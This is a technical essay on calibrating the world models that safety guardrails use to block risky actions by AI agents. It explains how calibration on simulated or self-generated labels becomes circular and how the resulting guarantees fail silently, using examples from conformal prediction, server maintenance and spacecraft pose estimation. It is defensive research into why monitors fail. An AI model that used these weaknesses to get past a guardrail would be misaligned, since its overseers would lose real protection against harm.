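# Calibrating a world model with simulated or self-generated labels: the circularity and its partial remedies

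## World models, calibration and the missing outcomes of actions not taken

A world model gives probabilities for what will follow from an action in a given situation. It might predict where a car on a given stretch of road will be two seconds after a steering command, or which files will still exist after a computer in a given state runs a command. Engineers write some world models by hand from known rules and train others on recorded data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks the ways of building one by how much safety each would give if it worked. It places a trained black-box simulator near the bottom and a model formally verified against the laws of physics near the top.

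Calibrating a world model means comparing its probabilities with what happens and adjusting them where they don't match. An action nobody took has no outcome to compare with, and the usual substitutes are outcomes generated by a simulator or by the world model itself. These generated outcomes may contain the same errors that calibration is meant to find.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers. It proposes actions such as deleting a log directory, upgrading a package or restarting a database. Before each action runs, a guardrail (software that can block the agent) queries a world model for the probability that the action will cause harm, such as an outage or lost data. If the probability is above 1%, the guardrail blocks the action and the agent has to propose something else. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

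Researchers have studied and built systems much like this. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, analyse guardrails that reject an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. In a simple version, the estimate runs over every state s′ that could follow from situation s and action a:

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P(harm | s′)

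A world model can go wrong by mispredicting the next state or by misjudging whether that state is harmful. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model might be used to judge harm, "perhaps unreliably".

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) put a predictive guardrail around agents that operate a desktop computer. A language model serves as the world model and predicts which safety policies an action would violate, now or later. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score, and the agent can take only actions that score at or below a threshold. In one of their cases, an agent that needs a different Python version changes it in the base environment. The change looks harmless but then breaks the package manager and other services that depended on the old version. They report safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks. However, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always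 Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving world-model predictions a larger role does not steadily improve safety. The SafePred score also measures severity, so it can't be checked for calibration as it stands, unlike the probability assumed in the server example.

The probabilities that matter here are small. Bengio and colleagues ran a simulated game of up to 25 steps in which one guardrail had access to the true harm probabilities, and the agent still died often with the threshold C set at 0.1. If each of 25 steps carries a 10% risk of death, the chance of dying during the game is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. An agent that takes thousands of actions needs a much lower threshold and a world model that estimates small probabilities reliably.

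### What the record leaves out

After six months, the company's log records the situation, the stated probability and the outcome for each action that ran. For each refused action, it records only the situation and the stated probability. It lacks the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the action had been taken. The log therefore has outcomes only for actions that the world model had already rated as safe.

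This difficulty predates AI agents. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, described it for bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When loan officers had approved a loan and the AI system predicted default, the repayment data showed who was right. When the officers had refused a loan that the AI system would have approved, there was no repayment data. A system more permissive than the past decision-makers is therefore harder to test on old records than a stricter one.

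The server data are lopsided in the same way. The company can check what happened after actions with a stated risk of 0.5%, but not what would have happened after actions with a stated risk of 40%, because it didn't take them. Its log would be the same whether all of those actions would have been harmless or all would have been disastrous.

The predicted probabilities for refused actions matter once someone moves the threshold or replaces the model, even though those actions never ran. An agent that refuses too much useful work costs money, so the company will want to estimate how many refusals were false alarms. In an emergency, it may also need to choose the least bad of several risky actions. Both uses depend on probabilities that have never been checked against outcomes. Statisticians can reweight a log to estimate the results of a changed policy, but only for actions that the old policy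 sometimes took.

Even for actions below the threshold, the log contains few harms to calibrate against. If allowed actions really carry at most 1% risk, a thousand of them will cause ten harms or fewer on average. A run without any harm is also weak evidence that the risk is that low. A hundred allowed actions will pass without harm 37% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and 13% of the time if it is 2%.

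### Where substitute outcomes come from

The direct remedy is to run some refused actions and observe the outcomes, but no one will agree to this for an action that might wipe a production database. Developers therefore use a simulator, which is any program, physics-based or learned, that produces outcomes in place of the real world. A simulator returns an outcome for every action, as many times as needed, without damaging anything real. Some fields have little besides simulated data. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) studies systems that estimate another spacecraft's position and orientation from camera images. The labelled images available for calibrating these systems are computer renderings, while the images they process in orbit are real.

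Learned world models now serve as simulators. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who test driving and robot-control policies inside video-generating world models and judge the policies' safety by the results. The paper objects that a model trained on human driving is reliable only for the combinations of situation and action that those drivers produced. If a policy behaves differently, the model's predictions are guesses. This is especially bad for the server company, which wants simulated outcomes for the actions that never ran.

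Oefinger and colleagues add that engineers can check a physics-based simulator against recordings, whereas a generative model's gap from reality is "immeasurable" because it generates futures that nobody recorded. That seems too strong, because the comparison is possible if someone can still carry out the action. The top level of their own scheme for accrediting such models even requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Their claim does hold for actions too dangerous to try.

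The easiest source of labels is the world model under test. It already assigns a probability to each outcome, so anyone can sample outcomes from it and record them as labels. A milder version uses predictions from other models. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller guardrail model on about 1,500 predictions generated by larger language models. They used the predictions for training, not calibration, but a prediction used as a label still records a model's output rather than an observed outcome.

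### Calibration of a probability, coverage of a set

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define it for a yes-or-no outcome Y and a model that states the probability f(X) in case X. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X).

If a model is calibrated, about one in 200 of the server actions it assigns a 0.5% risk will cause harm. Calibration is relative to a distribution of cases, so a model can be calibrated for one company's servers and badly miscalibrated for another's. A model that assigns every action the overall harm rate is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless to a guardrail because it doesn't distinguish risky actions from safe ones.

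Calibration also refers to the procedure that adjusts a model. The simplest version sorts labelled cases into bins by stated probability, then replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in its bin. In the server log, every bin above 1% is empty. Angelopoulos and colleagues assign empty bins a value of one half, a placeholder that gives no information about the refused actions.

Current world models need the adjustment. *CaliBench* (2026) compares video-generating models with textbook random processes whose true odds follow from a formula. Individual clips looked realistic, but the models put far too much probability on a few outcomes, often on a single one. Models that were close to perfectly calibrated when two outcomes were equally likely did much worse when one was far more likely than the other, as is the case with harm, which is rare.

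A world model can also return a set of outcomes in place of one probability: "the outage will last between 0 and 15 minutes". Coverage is the probability that such a prediction set contains the true outcome. The target is 1 − α, where α is the permitted miss rate, so α = 0.05 asks for 95% coverage. (α has nothing to do with the guardrail's 1% threshold, which limits the risk of an action. α limits how often the sets may miss.)

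### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to size prediction sets so that they reach a chosen coverage. The split version, which practitioners use most because it needs no retraining, has four steps. Suppose the outcome is the length of an outage in minutes.

1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training the world model.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the outcome fits the model's prediction. Here the score can be the gap between actual and predicted minutes.
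3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the score threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new action, keep every outcome whose score would be q or less. Those outcomes form the prediction set.

With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 12 minutes and the model predicts a 3-minute outage for the next action, the set runs from 0 to 15 minutes.

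The proof that this works is short, and it rests on exchangeability. Calibration and test cases are exchangeable if one could swap them in any way without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this. Now line up all n+1 scores, the 99 old ones and the score of the new case with its true outcome. Under exchangeability, and with no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 places in the order. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is among the k smallest, and the probability of that is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up,

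1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

With 99 cases the coverage is 95/100, exactly on target. Ties can push it above the upper limit, never below the lower one.

The argument holds even if the world model is poor. As Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, a poor model has large errors, which lead to a large q and wide sets. But the held-out cases must resemble the new one, and the server log doesn't meet this condition because a refused action is not exchangeable with a collection of allowed ones. The labels must also be true, because every score compares a prediction with an outcome, and the proof assumes that the recorded outcome is what happened.

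It also needs enough labels. With 18 cases and α = 0.05, k is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19. There is no 19th smallest score among 18, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible outage length. With 19 cases, k is still 19 and the largest score serves as q. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that when n + 1 is smaller than 1/α, the method can return only the set of all outcomes.

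The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. If fewer than 5% of actions cause harm, giving every action a prediction set containing only "no harm" reaches 95% coverage and misses every harm. The company would want 95% coverage among the harmful cases alone, a stronger target that Bashari and colleagues call label-conditional coverage. The usual method computes a separate threshold from just those cases, which requires at least 19 labels from real harms. At a true risk of 1% or less, the company should expect to run 1,900 allowed actions or more to collect them.

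### The circularity

Some safety proposals, including the guaranteed-safe AI of Dalrymple and colleagues and the Scientist AI that Bengio advocates, would let an AI system act only under a computed bound on harm. The bound depends on a world model, so it protects people only as far as the model's probabilities match reality. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to build a process that would supply data about harm.

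If the company fills the gaps in its log with simulated outcomes and runs the four steps on those, the rank argument still holds because simulated cases are exchangeable with further simulated cases. The sets therefore cover 95% of what the simulator produces. But if the simulator and the world model share a mistake, say about what breaks when a log directory disappears, the labels match the predictions, the scores are small, and the sets are narrow exactly where they should be wide. If the labels are samples from the world model, the procedure compares the model with itself. Chenni and colleagues call this kind of failure silent, because the sets keep a plausible size and shape and nothing in the output shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

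## Tracing where labels come from and which errors they can reveal

The prediction sets give no sign of a bad calibration set, so the check has to start with tracing what produced each label. A label may record an event in the world, or it may come from the world model under test, from a simulator that shares the model's data or assumptions, or from an independently built simulator.

Many labels combine an outcome from one source with a judgement from another. For example, the server company could try refused actions on a cloned machine running real software with artificial traffic, then have a language model read the logs and decide whether the result counts as harm. If the world model relies on the same language model to judge harm, this test can reveal wrong predictions about which services stop, but not misjudgements about which stoppages matter, because the prediction and the label would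 share them. The record of a label's origin therefore needs to include the source of both the outcome and the judgement.

### Labels from the model under test

Write p(x) for the probability of harm that the world model gives in case x, where x includes both the situation and the action. A developer who lets the model label its own cases draws a label Ỹ that equals 1 (harm) with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. Among all cases to which the model gives the same probability q,

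P(Ỹ = 1 | p(X) = q) = E[ P(Ỹ = 1 | X) | p(X) = q ] = E[ p(X) | p(X) = q ] = q.

The first step averages over the cases in the group, and the second follows from how the developer drew the labels. The result is the definition of perfect calibration, and it does not include the true probability of harm. Every model passes this test, including one that assigns probabilities at random.

Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 actions a 1% risk of harm and the true risk is 5%. Self-generated labels will show about 100 harms, give or take 10, so the model will appear well calibrated. Actually running the actions would produce about 500. Drawing a million labels instead of 10,000 only brings the observed rate closer to 1%.

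Splitting the cases into groups doesn't help. The proof holds within any group that the developer picks using x alone, so database restarts and weekend upgrades will each match their stated risks. Recalibration doesn't help either, because it replaces the stated 1% with the frequency observed among the labels, which is 1% plus sampling noise.

If a developer instead labels each case with its most probable outcome, the result is worse. At a stated risk of 1%, the most probable outcome is always "no harm", so the 10,000 labels contain no harms, and recalibration lowers the stated risk from 1% to zero.

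### Dawid's well-calibrated Bayesian

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved a closely related theorem about human forecasters. Each day, a weather forecaster who knows everything that has happened so far states a probability of rain for the next day. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts follow from one joint probability distribution Π over every possible course of events. Someone picks test days by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome. Dawid showed that, with Π-probability one, the difference between the fraction of test days with rain and the average forecast on those days shrinks to zero as the test days accumulate.

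The proof uses the forecast error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the stated probability. Under Π, each error has mean zero given the past. Dividing the error on the n-th test day by n and adding up the results gives a sum whose variance stays below ¼ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, however long the forecaster continues. A sum of mean-zero steps with bounded variance converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error goes to zero.

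The certainty in "with Π-probability one" comes from the forecaster's own distribution, Π. Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid, gave the example of a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on even-numbered days. That person is coherent but will be wrong within days. If 80% of days turn out warmer than a coherent forecaster's median forecast, the forecaster cannot coherently conclude that the forecasts are off, because Π gave such a run a probability close to zero. Even recalibrating the later forecasts is incoherent.

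Dawid found this troubling for the theory of rational belief but harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use such a program tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality. Self-generated labels remove that safeguard. The developer draws them from the model's own distribution, Π, so whatever is certain under Π happens, and the labels don't conflict with the predictions. Dawid doubted that a coherent distribution could avoid ever being miscalibrated by incorporating its own calibration record, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) showed that no such distribution exists.

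Dawid's forecaster learns every outcome. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the known theorems and found that without such feedback a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under a further condition. The server model gets no feedback on refused actions. Suppose it gives equal probability to two theories: deleting a certain log directory never causes harm, or it causes harm 10% of the time. The model then coherently forecasts a 5% risk every time, but its own beliefs imply that the long-run rate will be either zero or 10%, not 5%. If a developer draws each label separately at 5%, the labels won't reveal this mismatch. If the developer instead draws one theory first and then draws all the labels from it, they will reveal the mismatch but not which theory is true.

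### Simulators with shared and separate errors

Now suppose a simulator with a 3% harm rate labels the same 10,000 actions. About 300 labels show harm where the model's probabilities implied 100, so the comparison reveals an error, and recalibration raises the stated risk from 1% to 3%. This halves the gap from the true 5%, from four percentage points to two. The next batch of simulated labels again contains about 300 harms, which matches the new stated risk, so the model appears calibrated despite the remaining two-point error. If the company ran the actions, it would still see about 500 harms.

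Write m for the model's stated risk, s for the simulator's harm rate and r for the real one. Then

s − m = (r − m) − (r − s).

The left side is the discrepancy the developer sees, which equals the model's error minus the simulator's error, here 4 − 2 = 2 points. If the simulator errs by the same amount and in the same direction as the model, the discrepancy is zero.

The simulator and the world model share errors like these when they have a common origin. Both may have learned from the same six-month log, which records no database deletions. They may be built on the same pretrained language model. Or two engineers may have written separate programs that both assume backups always restore correctly. To find these links, a reviewer has to get the simulator's training records, base model and written assumptions, and compare each with the world model's. Even a simulator known for its realism,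 and accurate almost everywhere, can share the model's one dangerous mistake.

An independently built simulator also has errors, but there is no particular reason to expect them to match the model's. Suppose the model predicts a 1% risk of harm and the true rate is 5%. If the simulator's rate is 8%, the developer sees a discrepancy of seven points, and recalibrating to the simulator changes the estimate from four points too low to three points too high. If the simulator's rate is 0.2%, recalibration moves the model further from the truth. Independence makes an error in the model more likely to show up as a disagreement, but the developer can't tell from the disagreement alone which of the two is wrong. A large disagreement is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as a correction to apply. Agreement among several simulators is also evidence, but only to the extent that their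 errors are independent.

### Coverage under a simulator's labels

The same thing happens to prediction sets through the score threshold. Suppose the world model's errors in predicting the length of an outage are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in reality but 1 minute in the simulator. The nonconformity score is the size of the error, and the target is 90% coverage. With plenty of simulated cases, the threshold comes out at 1.645 minutes, because a standard normal value lies within 1.645 of zero 90% of the time. Real errors are twice as large, so they fall within 1.645 minutes only as often as a standard normal value falls within 0.82 of zero, about 59% of the time. The correct threshold is 3.29 minutes, so the company's intervals are half as wide as they should be.

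Self-generated labels can lead to this result. If the model's predicted distribution has a standard deviation of 1 minute, labels drawn from it produce the threshold of 1.645, and the conformal step adds nothing to the model's original uncertainty estimate.

Coverage on real cases is the fraction of real scores that fall at or below the simulated threshold. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives this formula for any pair of calibration and target distributions. Chenni and colleagues use the formula for spacecraft images and expect real scores to exceed simulated ones if a network makes larger errors on real images without becoming less confident. Their measurements on real images show the resulting loss of coverage.

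A short argument limits how bad this can get. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Apply it to the distributions of simulated and real scores, and take the event "the score is at most q", where q is the threshold. The real probability of this event can't fall more than d below the simulated one. Averaged over calibration sets, the simulated probability is at least 1 − α. Therefore

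real coverage ≥ 1 − α − d.

*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, derives a similar bound in a different way. It pairs calibration draws with test draws so that the two differ with probability only d. The original guarantee applies when they match, and the worst outcome when they differ is a miss.

The distance can be measured between whole cases or only between their scores, and scores are the better choice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that any shift affects the guarantee through the scores. Two sets of cases may also differ in ways that don't affect the scores, such as the names of the servers, so the distance between scores is never larger than the distance between cases and is often smaller.

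The bound holds in the outage example. The two score distributions have equal density at an error of about 1.36 minutes, with simulated errors more common below that and real errors more common above. About 82.6% of simulated errors and 50.3% of real errors are smaller than 1.36 minutes. The difference, about 0.32, is the total variation distance. The bound is therefore 0.90 − 0.32, or 58%, just under the true coverage of 59%.

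The bound comes this close only because the threshold of 1.645 minutes happens to lie near 1.36. For a 99% target, the threshold is 2.58 minutes and real coverage is about 80%, but the bound gives only 67%. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) criticizes total variation because it ignores where two score distributions differ, whereas the loss of coverage depends on their difference at one location. Total variation also ignores direction. If the simulator had the larger errors, the 90% threshold would be 3.29 minutes and would cover 99.9% of real outcomes, but the bound would still be 58%.

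The bound can't replace real outcomes, because computing d requires real scores, which need real labels. Unlabelled real cases can show that real situations differ from the simulated ones, but not that the same action leads to a different outcome. A developer with enough real labels to estimate d could estimate the coverage directly. The bound is more useful for examining an argument. Someone who calibrates on simulated labels with a 90% target and claims 85% real coverage can defend the claim by showing that d is at most 0.05, and a reviewer can ask for that evidence.

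Small distances can also mislead when harm is rare. The total variation distance between harm rates of 1% and 5% is only 0.04, which would mean losing four points of coverage. But a guardrail that relied on the 1% rate when the true rate was 5% would underestimate the danger fivefold.

### What self-generated labels can test

Mathematicians met this problem decades ago in inverse scattering, which reconstructs the shape of a hidden object from the waves it scatters. They often test a reconstruction method by computing the scattered waves from a known shape and checking whether the method recovers that shape. Colton and Kress (2017), in *Looking Back on Inverse Scattering Theory*, recall that by the early 1990s researchers had noticed how easily such a test becomes trivial. These researchers required the program generating the waves to be unconnected to the program inverting them, since the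 same approximation in both could otherwise cancel out. Tests that broke this rule became known as inverse crimes. As far as Colton and Kress know, the term first appeared in print in their own monograph.

Wirgin (2004) argues in *The inverse crime* that the practice isn't always worthless. In one example, he tries to locate a flat mirror from a single reflected wave. When the same exact formula generates and inverts the data, it returns the true position ϕ but also every position ϕ + nπ/k, where k is the wave number and n is any whole number. So even the easiest possible test shows that one measurement can't locate the mirror. Real data won't fix a method that fails on its own model's data, but the example suggests a remedy, which is to measure again at another frequency.

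Wirgin's other argument is less convincing. If a quadratic formula a₁ϕ + a₂ϕ² generates the data and a linear formula inverts them, the estimate is ϕ + (a₂/a₁)ϕ². With a₂/a₁ = 0.5 and a true value of 0.4, the method returns 0.48, an error of 20%. Wirgin concludes that someone who wants accurate results should use the same formula for both steps. But if nature follows the quadratic formula and the method assumes a linear one, users will get that 20% error in practice, and a test ought to show it.

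Machine learning has a problem related to the inverse crime but harder to notice. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, found that training algorithms on public data released for a different task can produce biased, overly optimistic results, and they demonstrated this on methods for solving inverse problems. A reviewer tracing labels therefore also has to check how the publishers processed the data before release, even when the data come from the real world.

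Statisticians have a standard procedure for the legitimate use, called simulation-based calibration. Suppose the server company has a hand-written failure model. It contains unknown quantities θ, such as the chance that a service depends on a given file, a prior distribution over θ, and rules for generating a log y from θ. The prior and the rules define a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each value of θ given an observed log. Computing that posterior exactly takes too long for a guardrail, so a neural network approximates it.

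*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes how to test such an approximation. The test draws a value θ̃ from the prior and simulates a log from it. The algorithm takes the log and draws L values from its posterior, and the test counts how many are smaller than θ̃. If the algorithm is exact, θ̃ and the L drawn values are exchangeable given the log, so the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to L. Conformal prediction uses the same rank argument, but for outcomes instead of parameters.

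The tester repeats this for many simulated logs and plots the counts in a histogram, which should be flat. A U shape indicates that the algorithm's posteriors are too narrow on average, a hump that they are too wide, and a slope that they are biased. One simulated log isn't enough to judge calibration, because 5% of random draws fall outside a correct 95% interval (*Bayesian Workflow*, 2020).

The test finds real defects. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated data sets to test automatic differentiation variational inference, a fast approximate method in the statistics program Stan, and found that it badly underestimated the slope in a simple linear regression. Stan's slower sampling method passed the test on a regression of the same kind. Talts and colleagues also fitted a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1 to data simulated from a prior with a standard deviation of 10.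 The histogram was U-shaped even though the computation was exact, so the test can also detect a mistake in how someone entered the model.

Talts and colleagues say the check is "limited exclusively to the computational aspect" of an analysis and gives no assurance that the model can capture the truth. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds "checking" to the name because the procedure measures miscalibration but doesn't correct it. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer version that tests whether the algorithm works given the observed data, instead of across everything the prior allows. That version is more relevant to the analysis at hand, but it still tests only the inference.

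In the server example, the neural network might predict a 1% risk of failure when the hand-written failure model implies 3% and the real rate is 5%. Labels drawn from the failure model can reveal the gap between 1% and 3%. The company can close that gap and then truthfully claim that its network matches its failure model. But those labels can't reveal the gap between 3% and 5%, because that error is in the failure model itself.

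### Tracing the labels of a published system

We can do such tracing for *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), which presents ways to predict the probability that a robot steered by camera images will be safe a given number of frames later. In one family of its predictors, a world model compresses recent images and forecasts the compressed images to come, and a separate classifier, the evaluator, scores the forecast for safety. A calibration step then turns the raw score into a probability.

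They bound the remaining error with a form of conformal prediction. They divide held-out cases into bins of equal size. For each bin, they repeat the following M times: draw a sample of cases with replacement, then measure the gap between the average predicted probability of safety and the fraction of cases that were safe. They then use the usual conformal rank rule, with α = 0.05, to choose one of the M gaps as the bin's error bound c. A new prediction g becomes the interval from g − c to g + c.

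The abstract mentions "theoretical calibration guarantees" and lists three benchmarks, but a reader needs the descriptions of each environment and safety label to learn what the guarantees refer to.

| Benchmark | What produced the outcome | How it became a safety label | What the bound refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | OpenAI Gym, a simulator | Simulated car on or off the track | The simulated car and its controller |
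| Cart pole | OpenAI Gym | Simulated pole within 6 degrees of upright | The simulated pole and its controller |
| Donkey car | A small physical car on a two-lane track | People labelled images by whether the car was in the right lane | That car, track and controller |

In the two Gym benchmarks, the world model makes the forecast and a separate program determines what happens to the car, so the model doesn't label its own forecasts. If the simulated car is the system of interest, those labels are true outcomes and the calibration is sound. If someone cited the result as evidence about a physical racing car, they would become simulated labels, with all the weaknesses described above. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used only the two simulators rather than driving records, because a safety study needs many violations and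 real data rarely contain them. Adding the donkey car later was therefore a substantial improvement. Labelling more than 10,000 images for it took five to ten hours.

On test data, the bounds contained the measured calibration errors 96.2% of the time for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the donkey car, against a target of 95%. Mao and colleagues split each benchmark's data at random into training, calibration, validation and test sets, so the test cases were new but came from the same environment. The racing car's average bound was 0.092. With that bound, a predicted 99% chance of safety becomes an interval from about 90% to 100%, which is far too wide for a guardrail with a 1% threshold.

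The definitions need the same scrutiny as the environments. In one place the paper defines the bin's frequency of safety by counting the cases where the *prediction* is safe, which, taken literally, would compare the model with itself. This is almost certainly a slip, because the algorithm and the theorem use the true safety of each case, as the 2024 version does. But anyone who implemented that definition would get a circular calibration that still produced a plausible bound.

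The resampling also narrows the theorem's guarantee to one more sample drawn from the same distribution as the M samples already used, all of which come from a single stored bin. Raising M adds no new outcomes to that bin. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the binned dataset, so the test results support applying the bounds to new cases more than the theorem does. They also state that every data point comes from an independent trajectory. For the donkey car, a reviewer should ask how many separate drives the 10,000 images came from, because neighbouring frames from one drive are not independent.

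Mao and colleagues also expect the predicted probability to reflect more uncertainty on a trajectory unlike the training data, which would widen the intervals. But the width depends only on the bin, and an overconfident network can put an unfamiliar case in a bin with a small bound. They also adapt the evaluator during use until it gives confident, consistent answers on altered copies of the same image. This step doesn't use outcomes, so it can make a wrong answer more confident as easily as a right one.

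They tested the adapted evaluator on 500 strongly shifted images per benchmark, which the world model had forecast and people had labelled by hand. For the racing car, the share of unsafe images it classified as safe fell from 53% to 7%. These labels record what a generated image shows. They can reveal that the evaluator misread the image, but not that the world model forecast the wrong future, because no car was ever in the position shown.

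Their ideas for future work include generating substitute unsafe examples with a generative model and having vision-language models label generated predictions automatically. Both would save labour and may work well for training. But if such labels entered the validation set, one model would have generated the outcome and another would have labelled it, so the bound would apply to the output of those two models, even for the donkey car.

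## Measuring what simulator-based coverage is worth on real data

A developer can test a simulator-based guarantee by sizing the prediction sets on simulated cases, applying them to real cases with known outcomes, and counting how often the sets contain those outcomes. Two studies from November 2026 did this for the spacecraft systems described earlier, which developers calibrate on computer renderings. A servicing craft uses such a system to find another craft's pose (its position and orientation) so that it can dock safely.

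Both studies use the *SPEED+* dataset (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021), which has 59,960 renderings of the Tango satellite and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale mockup in a laboratory. One robot arm held the mockup while another moved the camera, and a tracking system measured both, giving pose labels accurate to millimetres and fractions of a degree at close range. For the 6,740 Lightbox photographs, diffuse panels imitated sunlight reflected from Earth. For the 2,791 Sunlamp photographs, a lamp imitated direct sunlight, which causes glare and overexposed patches.

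The photographs have real labels, but they were taken in a laboratory rather than in orbit. Park and colleagues compared them with 25 photographs from Tango's mission and found that one network's errors were distributed similarly on both sets, which is encouraging, though 25 images is a small sample. They also removed some mockup photographs by hand, including Sunlamp images with reflections so strong that a person couldn't estimate the pose, so coverage on the remaining images is probably a little too high.

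### Empty sets and silent failures

Chenni and colleagues trained a network to find 11 keypoints on the satellite, such as corners and antenna tips. For each keypoint k, the network gives a probability to every pixel. Let u_k be the most probable pixel, p_k its probability and y_k the keypoint's true location. The nonconformity score of an image comes from Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*:

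s = max over k of p_k · ‖y_k − u_k‖

Multiplying by p_k gives errors more weight when confidence is higher, and taking the maximum makes the score depend on the worst keypoint. Calibration gives a score threshold q. In a new image, each keypoint gets a disk of radius q/p_k around u_k. With q = 2, the radius is 10 pixels if p_k is 0.2 and 40 pixels if p_k is 0.05. The prediction set contains every pose that puts all 11 keypoints inside their disks.

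Sometimes the disks contradict each other, no pose fits them all, and the set is empty. An empty set counts as a miss, but it warns the user not to trust the estimate. A silent failure is a non-empty set that excludes the true pose, so the user gets no warning. With calibration on unmodified renderings, the photographs divided as follows:

| Target | Lighting | Covered | Empty set | Silent failure |
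|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lightbox | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | Lightbox | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| 80% | Sunlamp | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | Lightbox | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| 70% | Sunlamp | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

Bad luck in drawing the calibration set can't explain shortfalls this large. Yang and Pavone give the distribution of coverage over different calibration sets when the cases are exchangeable. With 200 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 2 percentage points. When they calibrated on 200 photographs of small objects on a table and tested on the collection these came from, coverage generally stayed within 5 points of the target.

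After a user discards the empty sets on Sunlamp, about 22% of the remaining sets still exclude the true pose at the 90% target, and about 95% do at the 70% target. With many simpler prediction sets, the user doesn't even get an empty set as a warning. The server company's outage interval, for example, always contains the model's own prediction, so it is never empty and the user gets no warning when it misses the true value.

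At a 95% target, calibration on renderings did reach the intended coverage, with 96.6% of Lightbox images and 96.8% of Sunlamp images covered. Real scores are mostly larger than synthetic ones, but the worst 5% or so of renderings have such large scores that they push the threshold above nearly all the real scores. On Sunlamp, almost a third of the photographs have scores between the 90% and 95% thresholds. A developer who tested only the 95% target would have concluded that the renderings were good enough, even though coverage falls far short at a slightly lower target. Testing several targets needs no extra labels, because the same real scores can be used for every target.

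### The inflation factor

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, ran the check with a simpler network that outputs position and orientation directly. The orientation score is the angle between the predicted and true orientations, so the prediction set is a cone of fixed half-angle around the prediction. Dolgov calibrated the cones to 90% coverage on 1,000 renderings and tested them on 1,000 more. Coverage on the second set was 89–91%, so the procedure itself worked. On the photographs, the same cones contained the true orientation in 21–38% of cases on Lightbox and 9–15% on Sunlamp. These ranges span two training methods with three random seeds each. A cone is never empty, so no miss was flagged by an empty prediction set.

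Coverage gives the frequency of misses but not how much too small the regions are. For that, Dolgov reports an inflation factor, the amount by which a region's size must grow to restore the target coverage on real data:

inflation factor = threshold needed on real data / threshold from simulated data

In the earlier outage example, where real errors were twice as large as simulated ones, the factor is 3.29/1.645 = 2. In one of Dolgov's runs, the cone's half-angle is 0.46 radians (26 degrees) and the Sunlamp factor is 6.07, so the half-angle would have to increase to 2.79 radians (160 degrees). The original cone contains about 0.5% of all possible orientations and the enlarged one about 78%, which is too many to be useful for docking. For position, the largest factor is 13.4, which would enlarge the sphere's radius from 38 centimetres to about 5 metres, around a target at most about 10 metres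 away.

A low inflation factor can occur because the original region was already very large. When Dolgov kept the pretrained part of the network fixed and trained only its final layers, the rotation factors on Sunlamp were 1.2 to 1.4 and coverage was 53–71%, but the cones contained 42–56% of all orientations before any enlargement. Coverage and inflation factors therefore both need to be reported with the size of the original region.

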